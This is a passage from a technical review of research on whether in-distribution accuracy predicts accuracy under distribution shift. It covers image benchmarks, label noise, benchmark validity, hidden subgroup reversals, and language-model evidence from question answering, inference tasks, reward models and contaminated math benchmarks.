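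If the variance rises only to 1, the OOD error is 0.68, so using x₂ helps on both distributions. The break-even variance is 1.5. Teney and colleagues therefore expect rising lines under mild shifts, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, and falling lines under larger shifts, though they call this ordering informal.

### Ten networks on Camelyon17

To look for a falling trend in real data, Teney and colleagues used Camelyon17, on which Miller and colleagues had found no clear line. They took ten convolutional networks that the makers of the data set had trained with different seeds, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer, a linear classifier, from random starting weights. They used ten retraining seeds per network and trained for 1 to 10 passes through the data, which produced 1,000 ERM classifiers.

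They also trained a second collection of classifiers to differ from one another, in groups of 24 that learned together on the same frozen features. For each training image, the method computes the gradient of each classifier's top score with respect to the features, to find the features that affect that score most. A penalty added to the training loss sums the dot products of these gradients over all pairs of classifiers in a group. The dot product is large when two classifiers depend on the same features in the same way, so the penalty pushes them towards different features. Repeating this for every network, seed and training length gave 24,000 classifiers.

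Among the ERM classifiers built on one network, the retraining seed mattered little. Across classifiers trained for different numbers of passes, higher ID accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. Enlarged plots show this trend for nearly all ten networks, but it is hard to see otherwise because the ID accuracies were so close together.

The diverse classifiers cover a much wider range of accuracies and make the fall in OOD accuracy obvious. They also show a rising trend next to it, which suggests OOD accuracy increases with ID accuracy up to a peak and then declines. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is not clear for every network, because even the diverse classifiers leave large parts of the plot empty.

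### Whether earlier studies sampled too narrowly

Wenzel and colleagues studied 172 pairs of data sets and found none where OOD accuracy tended to fall as held-out accuracy rose. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. Researchers usually vary the architecture, but different architectures learn by similar methods and tend to pick up similar features, so their accuracies cover only part of the plot. Overall OOD accuracy also differs from seed to seed, so plotting networks from several seeds together can hide a falling trend within each seed.

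To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues replotted their ERM classifiers, keeping only those trained for ten passes and pooling all ten networks. The dots formed a vertical column like the one Wenzel and colleagues attribute to underspecification. Such a column can therefore hide a falling trend, but this doesn't show that the columns in the earlier study did, and that study had also varied the length of training.

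Selecting models by ID accuracy can hide a trend too. *Spawrious* (2023) introduces a benchmark of computer-generated dog images in which each breed tends to appear on a particular background. The methods it compares all reach 98–99% ID accuracy, but the best and worst differ by 11.36 points on average after the shift. *Spawrious* reports no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues object that tuning every method for ID accuracy leaves a range of ID accuracies too narrow for any trend to appear.

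The criticism does not explain the linear trend on CIFAR-10, where Miller and colleagues tested networks at every stage of training and found that the networks' accuracies stayed on the line. Miller and colleagues' conjecture about ERM models did not cover Camelyon17.

The Camelyon17 evidence also depends heavily on classifiers that ordinary training would not produce. Teney and colleagues chose the strength of the diversity penalty to get a wide range of ID accuracies. A developer selecting by held-out score would have rejected the classifiers with lower ID accuracy, and without them the falling trend covers only a narrow range. Still, the diverse classifiers show that the frozen features allowed a better result at the new hospital than ordinary training found.

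The experiments on five other data sets don't have this weakness. Teney and colleagues used only well-known methods there: ERM, training on a balanced mix of classes, mixup (training on blends of two examples), a selective version of mixup, and a correction for changed class proportions. They plotted results from every training epoch, with ten seeds per method.

| Data set and task | OOD accuracy | Relation to ID accuracy |
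|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts, 172 subject categories | papers from another period | clear trade-off within and across methods |
| Waterbirds, two types of bird | worst group of bird and background | falling trends |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | worst group of label and topic, such as a religion | small trade-off for linear classifiers, larger after fine-tuning |
| Yearbook portraits, male or female | another period, average and worst five years | mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
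| Hospital records, readmission or not | another period | mostly rising |

Waterbirds is synthetic, and its test data were designed to break the link between bird and background, with each type of bird appearing equally often over land and over water. Accuracy on the worst group, used for Waterbirds and CivilComments, mainly reflects the examples where the spurious feature fails, so a trade-off there is unsurprising. The research abstracts are the most convincing case, because the shift comes from time alone and the measure is ordinary accuracy. Stopping training at the best ID score there meant missing the best OOD score. The comparison across methods is weaker evidence than the comparison across passes, because the accuracy line was never meant to cover methods that correct for class proportions.

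Training methods other than ERM can also remove the trade-off. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods on Camelyon17 build in knowledge of the task and beat all the classifiers in their study on both ID and OOD accuracy. The trade-off they found applies to linear classifiers on one set of features, not to the task itself.

### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Errors in the training labels can also cause falling trends. According to Sanyal and colleagues' bound, discussed earlier, a shift does the most damage to a classifier that gives weight to many irrelevant features, and memorizing wrong labels makes a classifier do this. Suppose a training image of the digit 3 is labeled "five or more". A network cannot get that label from the digit's shape, so to fit the training data perfectly it has to rely on irrelevant details that single out this image. Relying on those details may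 do little harm on ordinary held-out data, but a shift can change them.

Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with 300 features, only one of which mattered, and wrong labels on 20% of the examples by default. More training data raised ID accuracy with or without label errors. OOD accuracy also rose with clean labels but fell with noisy ones, because a larger data set with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorize. The falling trend was strongest when the shift pointed directly against the classifier's weights, and it reversed as the shift became perpendicular to them. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' theorem about shifts in a random direction.

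Two experiments with neural networks gave similar results. The first used coloured handwritten digits, with the colour partly predicting the label. The networks trained until they fitted every training label. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, and moved in opposite directions when many were.

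The other experiment used a version of the FMoW satellite images in which the type of building or land use is linked to the region of the world. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | perfect | rising |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | perfect | falling |
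| Noise with probability 0.5 | imperfect, for example because training stopped early | rising, but weaker than with clean labels |

The link between region and label was therefore not enough on its own to make the trend fall, and in a further experiment neither was label noise. A noise probability of 0.5 is very high, and many developers stop training before a network has memorized everything, so this mechanism probably matters less in practice than in the experiment. It is harder to dismiss for large data sets collected automatically from the web, because these contain more errors and extra data made the problem worse in the simulation.

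### Curved trends between groups

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can also change direction. In a subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, compared accuracy on the majority and minority groups and found a "moon shape", a curve that bends upwards. The shape persisted across architectures, training settings, training durations and degrees of imbalance. In controlled experiments, a stronger spurious correlation in the training data made the relation more curved.

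Suppose most training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, and the minority group has the backgrounds swapped. An untrained model gets about 50% on both groups. A model that has learned mainly the background might get 85% on the majority and 25% on the minority. As models learn to recognize the birds themselves, they might reach 92% and 55%, then 95% and 80%. Minority accuracy falls and then rises as majority accuracy improves. Teney and colleagues similarly describe a transition point between models that show a negative correlation and models that show a positive one.

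A developer who compares only strong models on such a task would see accuracy after the shift rise with ID accuracy. On Camelyon17, it rose first and then fell at the highest ID accuracies, so the trend among weaker models does not reliably predict the trend among the best ones.

### Whether the benchmarks favour a rising line

The accuracy line might look more general than it is if researchers mostly test on shifts that leave spurious features useful. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue this about benchmarks for domain generalization, which aims to train models that keep working on new distributions. Ordinary ERM often achieves the best OOD accuracy on these benchmarks, which is surprising if spurious features are as harmful as the field assumes. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that many of the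 benchmarks lack the kind of shift they are meant to test.

In the background example, if the background is right on b percent of images after the shift, OOD accuracy is 85 + (b − 85)q. Relying on the background therefore lowers OOD accuracy only if b is below 85, the accuracy of shape. If b falls from 95 to 90, the background becomes less reliable, but the model that uses it most is still the most accurate on both distributions. On a benchmark with this shift, a method that removed reliance on this spurious feature would lower accuracy and look like a failure.

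An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a shift reliably tests whether avoiding spurious features helps if it reverses the non-causal correlations or makes their signal weak enough relative to the noise. It also shows that ID and OOD accuracy are not strongly positively correlated on benchmarks with such a reversal. A strong positive correlation is therefore a sign that a benchmark cannot test whether avoiding spurious features helps.

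The absence of a linear trend doesn't show that a benchmark is a good test of spurious features, because near-duplicate test images or label noise can also remove the trend.

Colored MNIST, the family of coloured-digit data sets that includes Sanyal and colleagues' digits, can satisfy the condition. In one version, the correlation between colour and label is +90% and +80% in two domains and −90% in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that baseline methods are accurate in the first two domains and do poorly in the third. When the researchers added a domain at −80%, the worst-case accuracy came much closer to the median. Examples in which the spurious feature fails can therefore help, if developers can get them.

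*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) starts from the observation that published results on these benchmarks often disagree, and it reaches a related conclusion. It examines eight benchmarks and 22 methods for reducing reliance on spurious features. Among its requirements for a valid benchmark are that ERM should fail on it and that methods should score differently on it. On the ImageNetBG benchmark, accuracy was not much lower for any group of images than for the others, and all the methods scored about the same.

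These criticisms limit what a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can prove about spurious features, but the correlation is still real. If the benchmarks contain realistic shifts, and spurious features stay useful under most of them, then developers are right to maximize ID accuracy most of the time. If a benchmark were valid only when it lacked this correlation, no valid benchmark could show that ERM is robust. That requirement makes sense for comparing methods that remove spurious features, but benchmarks chosen this way cannot show how often ERM fails in use.

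### Reversals hidden in an average

Accuracy on a test set is an average over its images, so the line for the whole set can slope upward while the line for some of the images slopes downward. Suppose a 90%-accurate model replaces an 80%-accurate one, but accuracy on 5% of the images falls from 60% to 40%. The overall score doesn't show this loss because accuracy on the other 95% rises from about 81% to 93%.

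Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues showed that such images exist in the CIFAR-10 family. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) studies accuracy one example at a time and introduces CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of images on which classifiers with higher ID accuracy do worse. They selected the images for this purpose, so CIFAR-10-Neg proves that a reversal is possible with ordinary classifiers, but not that one would occur without deliberate selection.

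Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets in widely used benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per benchmark and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to make accuracy on the selected examples correlate as negatively as possible with ID accuracy. A penalty keeps the subset near a chosen size. They then measured the correlation on models that they had not used for the selection.

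The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The full OOD sets all have a strong positive correlation.

| Data set and shift | OOD examples | Largest subset with a falling trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, new identity groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
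| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, photographs and paintings to sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. For Terra Incognita, it is 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The excluded examples, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, tend to resemble the training data, while the selected ones include partly hidden animals and infrared photographs.

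Salaudeen and colleagues found that random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, while the examples that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so the method does more than pick hard images. Rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, showed the same pattern. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families. The correlation often stayed positive when they instead selected the images farthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP's features.

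The method searches for a falling trend, so the size of the subsets can mislead. A subset with a negative correlation can include many images on which better models do no worse, as long as enough others pull the average down. Raw accuracy rises on the full X-ray set, so it must rise at least 3.3 times as steeply on the remaining 23% of images as it falls on the selected 77%. The fall may therefore be shallow. A correlation measures the direction and tightness of a trend but not its slope, so a value of −0.60 doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose.

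Label errors may also contribute. If the recorded label of an X-ray is wrong, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified images counts against general difficulty as an explanation but does not fully rule it out.

It is also hard to say what the selected examples have in common. In the patient data that come with the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues found small but statistically significant differences between the subset and the full set. For instance, the label "Pleural Other", for certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs, applies to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. For three of the other data sets, they generated descriptions with language and vision models, but these were not consistent.

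The reversal did not appear in zero-shot vision-language models, which are not trained specifically on the ID data. For these models, every correlation that Salaudeen and colleagues report between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples is positive, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. This fits the view that the reversal comes from features that models learn from the ID data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating the positive correlations as evidence of robustness, because the ID data and the selected examples are both OOD for these models, or may both have been in their training data.

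The preprint states that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of aggregation, while Salaudeen and colleagues' published abstract says only that it "can be". The evidence supports the weaker wording, since the accuracy line correctly describes average accuracy on the full set, though that average leaves out what happens in the subsets.

### How often deployment reverses the trend

Teney and colleagues write that it is difficult to estimate how common falling trends are, and nobody has a representative sample of real deployments. Wenzel and colleagues found no falling trends in their 172 pairs, which suggests that such trends are uncommon for average accuracy in image classification, though the charge that they sampled narrowly weakens that evidence. Teney and colleagues also cite a later study by Naganuma and colleagues, which tried a wider range of training settings and found more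 varied relations than a straight line.

One reply to the subset results is that a correlation that holds in aggregate is not spurious, so a model is right to use a feature that still helps on average after the shift. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this view to Wenzel and colleagues, and answer that some correlations, such as the one between occupation and gender, persist because society reproduces them. A model that relies on such a correlation can look accurate on both the training and the test distribution while still failing people who don't fit the pattern.

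A developer's choice of model depends on how common the difficult examples are in use. Suppose model A is right on 80% of images with the usual background and 60% of those with a swapped one, while model B is right on 90% and 40%. If p is the share of swapped images, A's accuracy in percent is 80 − 20p and B's is 90 − 50p. B has the higher held-out score and is the better choice when p is below one third. The share of difficult examples could be above one third for a camera trap that works mostly at night, or a clinic that mainly sees patients with pleural conditions, even if it is lower in the benchmark as a whole. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen as saying that such robustness matters in "some critical situations", which is a claim about particular uses rather than deployment in general.

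Developers who expect a reversal can measure accuracy separately on the groups where a spurious feature fails, but their data often contains very few examples from these groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting models that rely on such features, choosing settings by accuracy averaged over groups of validation images. This score consistently overestimated test performance. On one task with photographs of faces, choosing by this score also produced a setting that generalized worse than another the researchers had tried. When a minority group has as few as two validation images, a model can be selected because it got both right by chance.

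## The evidence for language models

The image studies usually have a clear in-distribution data set, because the researchers trained each network on labelled data and held some of it back for testing. For language models, "in-distribution" can mean several things. Developers first pretrain a network to predict missing or following words in a very large text collection. They may then fine-tune it on a labelled task or describe the task in the input.

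| What counts as ID | ID score | Example of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning task | accuracy on held-out examples of that task | questions about product reviews instead of encyclopedia articles |
| The pretraining text | how well the model predicts held-out text from the collection | a kind of text that the collection lacks |
| A familiar benchmark | score on a published test | newly written questions of the same kind |

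The image studies define the accuracy line for models trained on ID data, and only the fine-tuning task fits that definition. With a familiar benchmark, outsiders often can't tell whether a model's training data resemble the old questions, the new ones or both.

Pretraining data comes largely from the web, where many benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the test questions. It can then score well by repeating memorized answers, so its score overstates its accuracy on new questions. Even if the new questions come from the same distribution, the model would fall below the others on a scatter plot, just as a model that handles a distribution shift badly would.

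### Question answering

The clearest evidence for a line comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each example pairs a Wikipedia passage with a question whose answer is a stretch of the passage. The usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a correct one. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the original collection procedure to build four new test sets, one from new Wikipedia articles and three from other kinds of text, and tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on them. For a human baseline, the graduate students and postdocs on the team practised on 500 training examples, then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set.

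| New test set | Average F1 lost by models | Slope | R² | F1 lost by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, new articles | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 3.0 |

In-distribution (ID) here means the fine-tuning task. The slopes and R² values are on the raw scale; on the probit scale, R² for Amazon rises to 0.94. Since human scores fell by at most three points, the new questions are probably not much harder in themselves. Differences in answer type, sentence structure and required reasoning also explained little of the drop in the models' scores.

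The models ranked in broadly the same order when the test shifted to Amazon reviews. A standard version of BERT, a language model from Google, ranked 8th on both tests, and a much older model moved only from 93rd to 95th. Miller (2022) concludes in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that scores on such benchmarks are brittle but that the ranking of models often carries over.

Models with nearly equal SQuAD scores could still differ on other datasets. XLNet and XLNet-123, two submissions from the same model family, scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD, but 81.7 and 85.7 on Amazon reviews. The confidence intervals are about half a point either side, so sampling error can't explain the 4-point gap on Amazon reviews. XLNet also lost nearly 10 points on New York Times articles, far more than similar models. But because these are separate submissions, the comparison doesn't show how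 changing only the random seed would affect the scores.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to over 350 models and 15 shifted data sets, again with SQuAD as the ID task. Fully fine-tuned models followed one trend on the logit scale, whatever their architecture. Robustness did not noticeably improve with methods that update only a few weights, or with two methods designed to increase it.

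Models that had not trained on SQuAD lay well above this trend, so they had positive effective robustness. Some received only the question and passage, while others also received a few solved examples. The best fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best model given solved examples, but the two did about equally well on the other data sets. Among GPT models, raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered effective robustness, much as fine-tuning does in image models.

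The trend is an average over 15 data sets, and two depart from it. On SearchQA, which uses quiz-show questions, gains on SQuAD brought smaller improvements than on the other data sets. On DROP, which requires reasoning with numbers, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after passing an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD.

Most fine-tuned models in this study had a single run. As a check, Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, six times with different data orders and starting weights for the final layer. Average effective robustness hardly differed between runs. This is some evidence against underspecification, but a run that did well on one data set and badly on another could still have the same average as the others.

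### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large data set for natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the data order and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples, and pairs of runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of these examples on average.

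They then used HANS, a stress test for shortcuts that models are likely to learn from MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But "the judge thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "the pilot thanked the judge". The table shows accuracy, in percent, on sentence pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Type of sentence pair | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
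|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive sentence | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

These models come from one pipeline and have nearly equal ID accuracy, so the first four rows are strong evidence of underspecification. Even with only 100 sentence pairs of each type, sampling error would have a standard deviation of at most five points.

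The failure on passive sentences is different, because every run got nearly all of them wrong. This resembles structural conflict, but a model that understood passives would not necessarily do worse on MNLI. The runs may all make this error because they started from BERT's pretrained weights.

The spread also depends on how finely researchers divide the test. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% over all the sentence pairs that defeat the word-overlap shortcut, which form one of six broad categories in HANS. The runs were fairly consistent on the other five. If the categories count equally, a 50-point range in one of them changes the overall score by only about eight points.

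*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the same 100 models. The runs that used sentence structure and those that relied on word overlap lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of weights with low training loss. The pipeline therefore seems to reach at least two kinds of solution that MNLI accuracy does not distinguish.

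### Reward models

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the runs would vary even more if each were pretrained separately. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including D'Amour and Heller, varied the pretraining seed of reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them.

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If the model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, its probability that people prefer the second is σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ is the logistic function. ID accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from this fine-tuning task.

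Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models of the largest size had a mean ID accuracy of 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On conversations with an assistant, the mean was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points.

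The shift comes from the way developers use a reward model. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reward models with other pretraining seeds scored the chosen answers much lower than the model that had chosen them did. Models that shared its pretraining seed gave the answers higher scores than models with other seeds did. With 16 answers to choose from, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time.

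A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the answers' true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and each reward model adds its own independent normal error with the same standard deviation. Each model then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If model A picks the answer it scores highest out of 16, that score averages 2.50, but the answer's true quality averages only 1.25, and so does its score from model B. If B shared A's errors, its score would also average 2.50, and the models' agreement would be misleading.

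The shift therefore depends on the model, which breaks the key assumption of the theorem about shifts in a random direction. Training a language model to raise its reward, instead of only selecting among its answers, has a similar effect. After such training on the Reddit summaries task, the reward models agreed less on how to rank the answers, especially when their pretraining seeds differed.

Averaging several reward models improved the selected summaries, as measured by a larger reward model. The larger model scored the selected summary higher than one from the original language model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with five that had different pretraining seeds. It was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

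Averaging did not remove errors that all the reward models made. After training against the averaged score for assistant conversations, about half of the language model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Training with new seeds can't reveal errors that all the models share, but the differences between pretraining seeds are good evidence of underspecification. The experiment compares reward scores, not accuracy on human choices after the shift, so it can't show whether accuracy-on-the-line holds there.

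### Larger fine-tuned models

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that do well on one shift also tend to do well on another. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo 2, on 32 to 128 examples from one of two inference data sets, MNLI or SNLI. They then tested checkpoints from each run on the ID task and on seven other data sets.

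For each shifted data set, they predicted a checkpoint's accuracy from its ID accuracy and kept the residual, which is a kind of effective robustness. They then correlated the residuals from different data sets. If some checkpoints were more robust in general, these correlations would be mostly positive, but they found no consistent pattern. The correlation between the same two data sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models did not have stronger correlations. However, correlations don't depend on the size of the residuals, so they can't measure underspecification.

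Two models with nearly equal average ID accuracy can be compared directly. The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on 128 MNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | OPT, 13 billion weights | OLMo 2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | 83.9 | 81.8 |
| SciTail | 71.3 | 53.7 |
| HANS | 57.0 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | 52.3 | 68.3 |
| PAWS | 48.5 | 66.9 |

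Each model far outperforms the other on at least one test. But they come from different pipelines, and their ID accuracies match only on average, since OLMo 2's had a standard deviation of 12 points across its three runs. Boglioni and colleagues also could not determine whether the models' pretraining data included the test data.

Such large differences in ID accuracy between runs are not unusual. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of about 3.6 points) across five seeds on COPA, a small language task. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the larger version of BERT had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on a paraphrase task, and the researchers estimate that most of it reflects real differences between runs. Neither result concerns a shift, but both show that runs of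 one pipeline can differ more in ID accuracy than McCoy and colleagues' runs did.

There is little evidence on current large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. The strongest seed experiments used BERT and T5 models with at most 3 billion weights. The image results can't fill this gap, because the accuracy line for image models already changes with their pretraining data.

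### Rewritten and newly collected benchmarks

For many commercial models, outsiders can only compare scores on a familiar benchmark with scores on new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

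GSM1k closely matched GSM8k. People picked out the GSM1k problem from among four GSM8k problems 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. But some models, especially in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both.

Zhang and colleagues grouped models by GSM8k score and showed that models with similar scores differ on new problems. Memorization probably explains part of this difference, since models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. The difference is therefore poor evidence of underspecification, which concerns models that perform similarly on data they have not seen.

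Studies that reword existing benchmark questions give mixed evidence on whether models keep their ranking. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy but largely preserved their ranking. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a theory of capability, tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on reworded questions from eight tasks. Accuracy rose for some model-task pairs and fell for others, which can change the order on a leaderboard. Both papers treat the original benchmark as the familiar distribution, and both focus more on whole rankings than on models with similar original scores.

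When a ranking does change, the problem may be the new questions. *SSP-Bench* (2026) proposes checking safety and security tests by breaking the old benchmark into the separate abilities it measures. Disagreement concentrated in a few abilities suggests a problem with the benchmark, while disagreement spread evenly across them suggests that the cause is in the models.

In materials science, *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older benchmark, MaScQA, but were 18.7 points apart on its own, harder problems. MaScQA may have been too easy to separate them, like the image tests where every model scored close to 100%. The new ranking was stable when the researchers resampled the problems 10,000 times, with GPT-6 Astra first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the samples. Resampling tests whether there are enough problems, but not whether the ranking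 would carry over to another benchmark.
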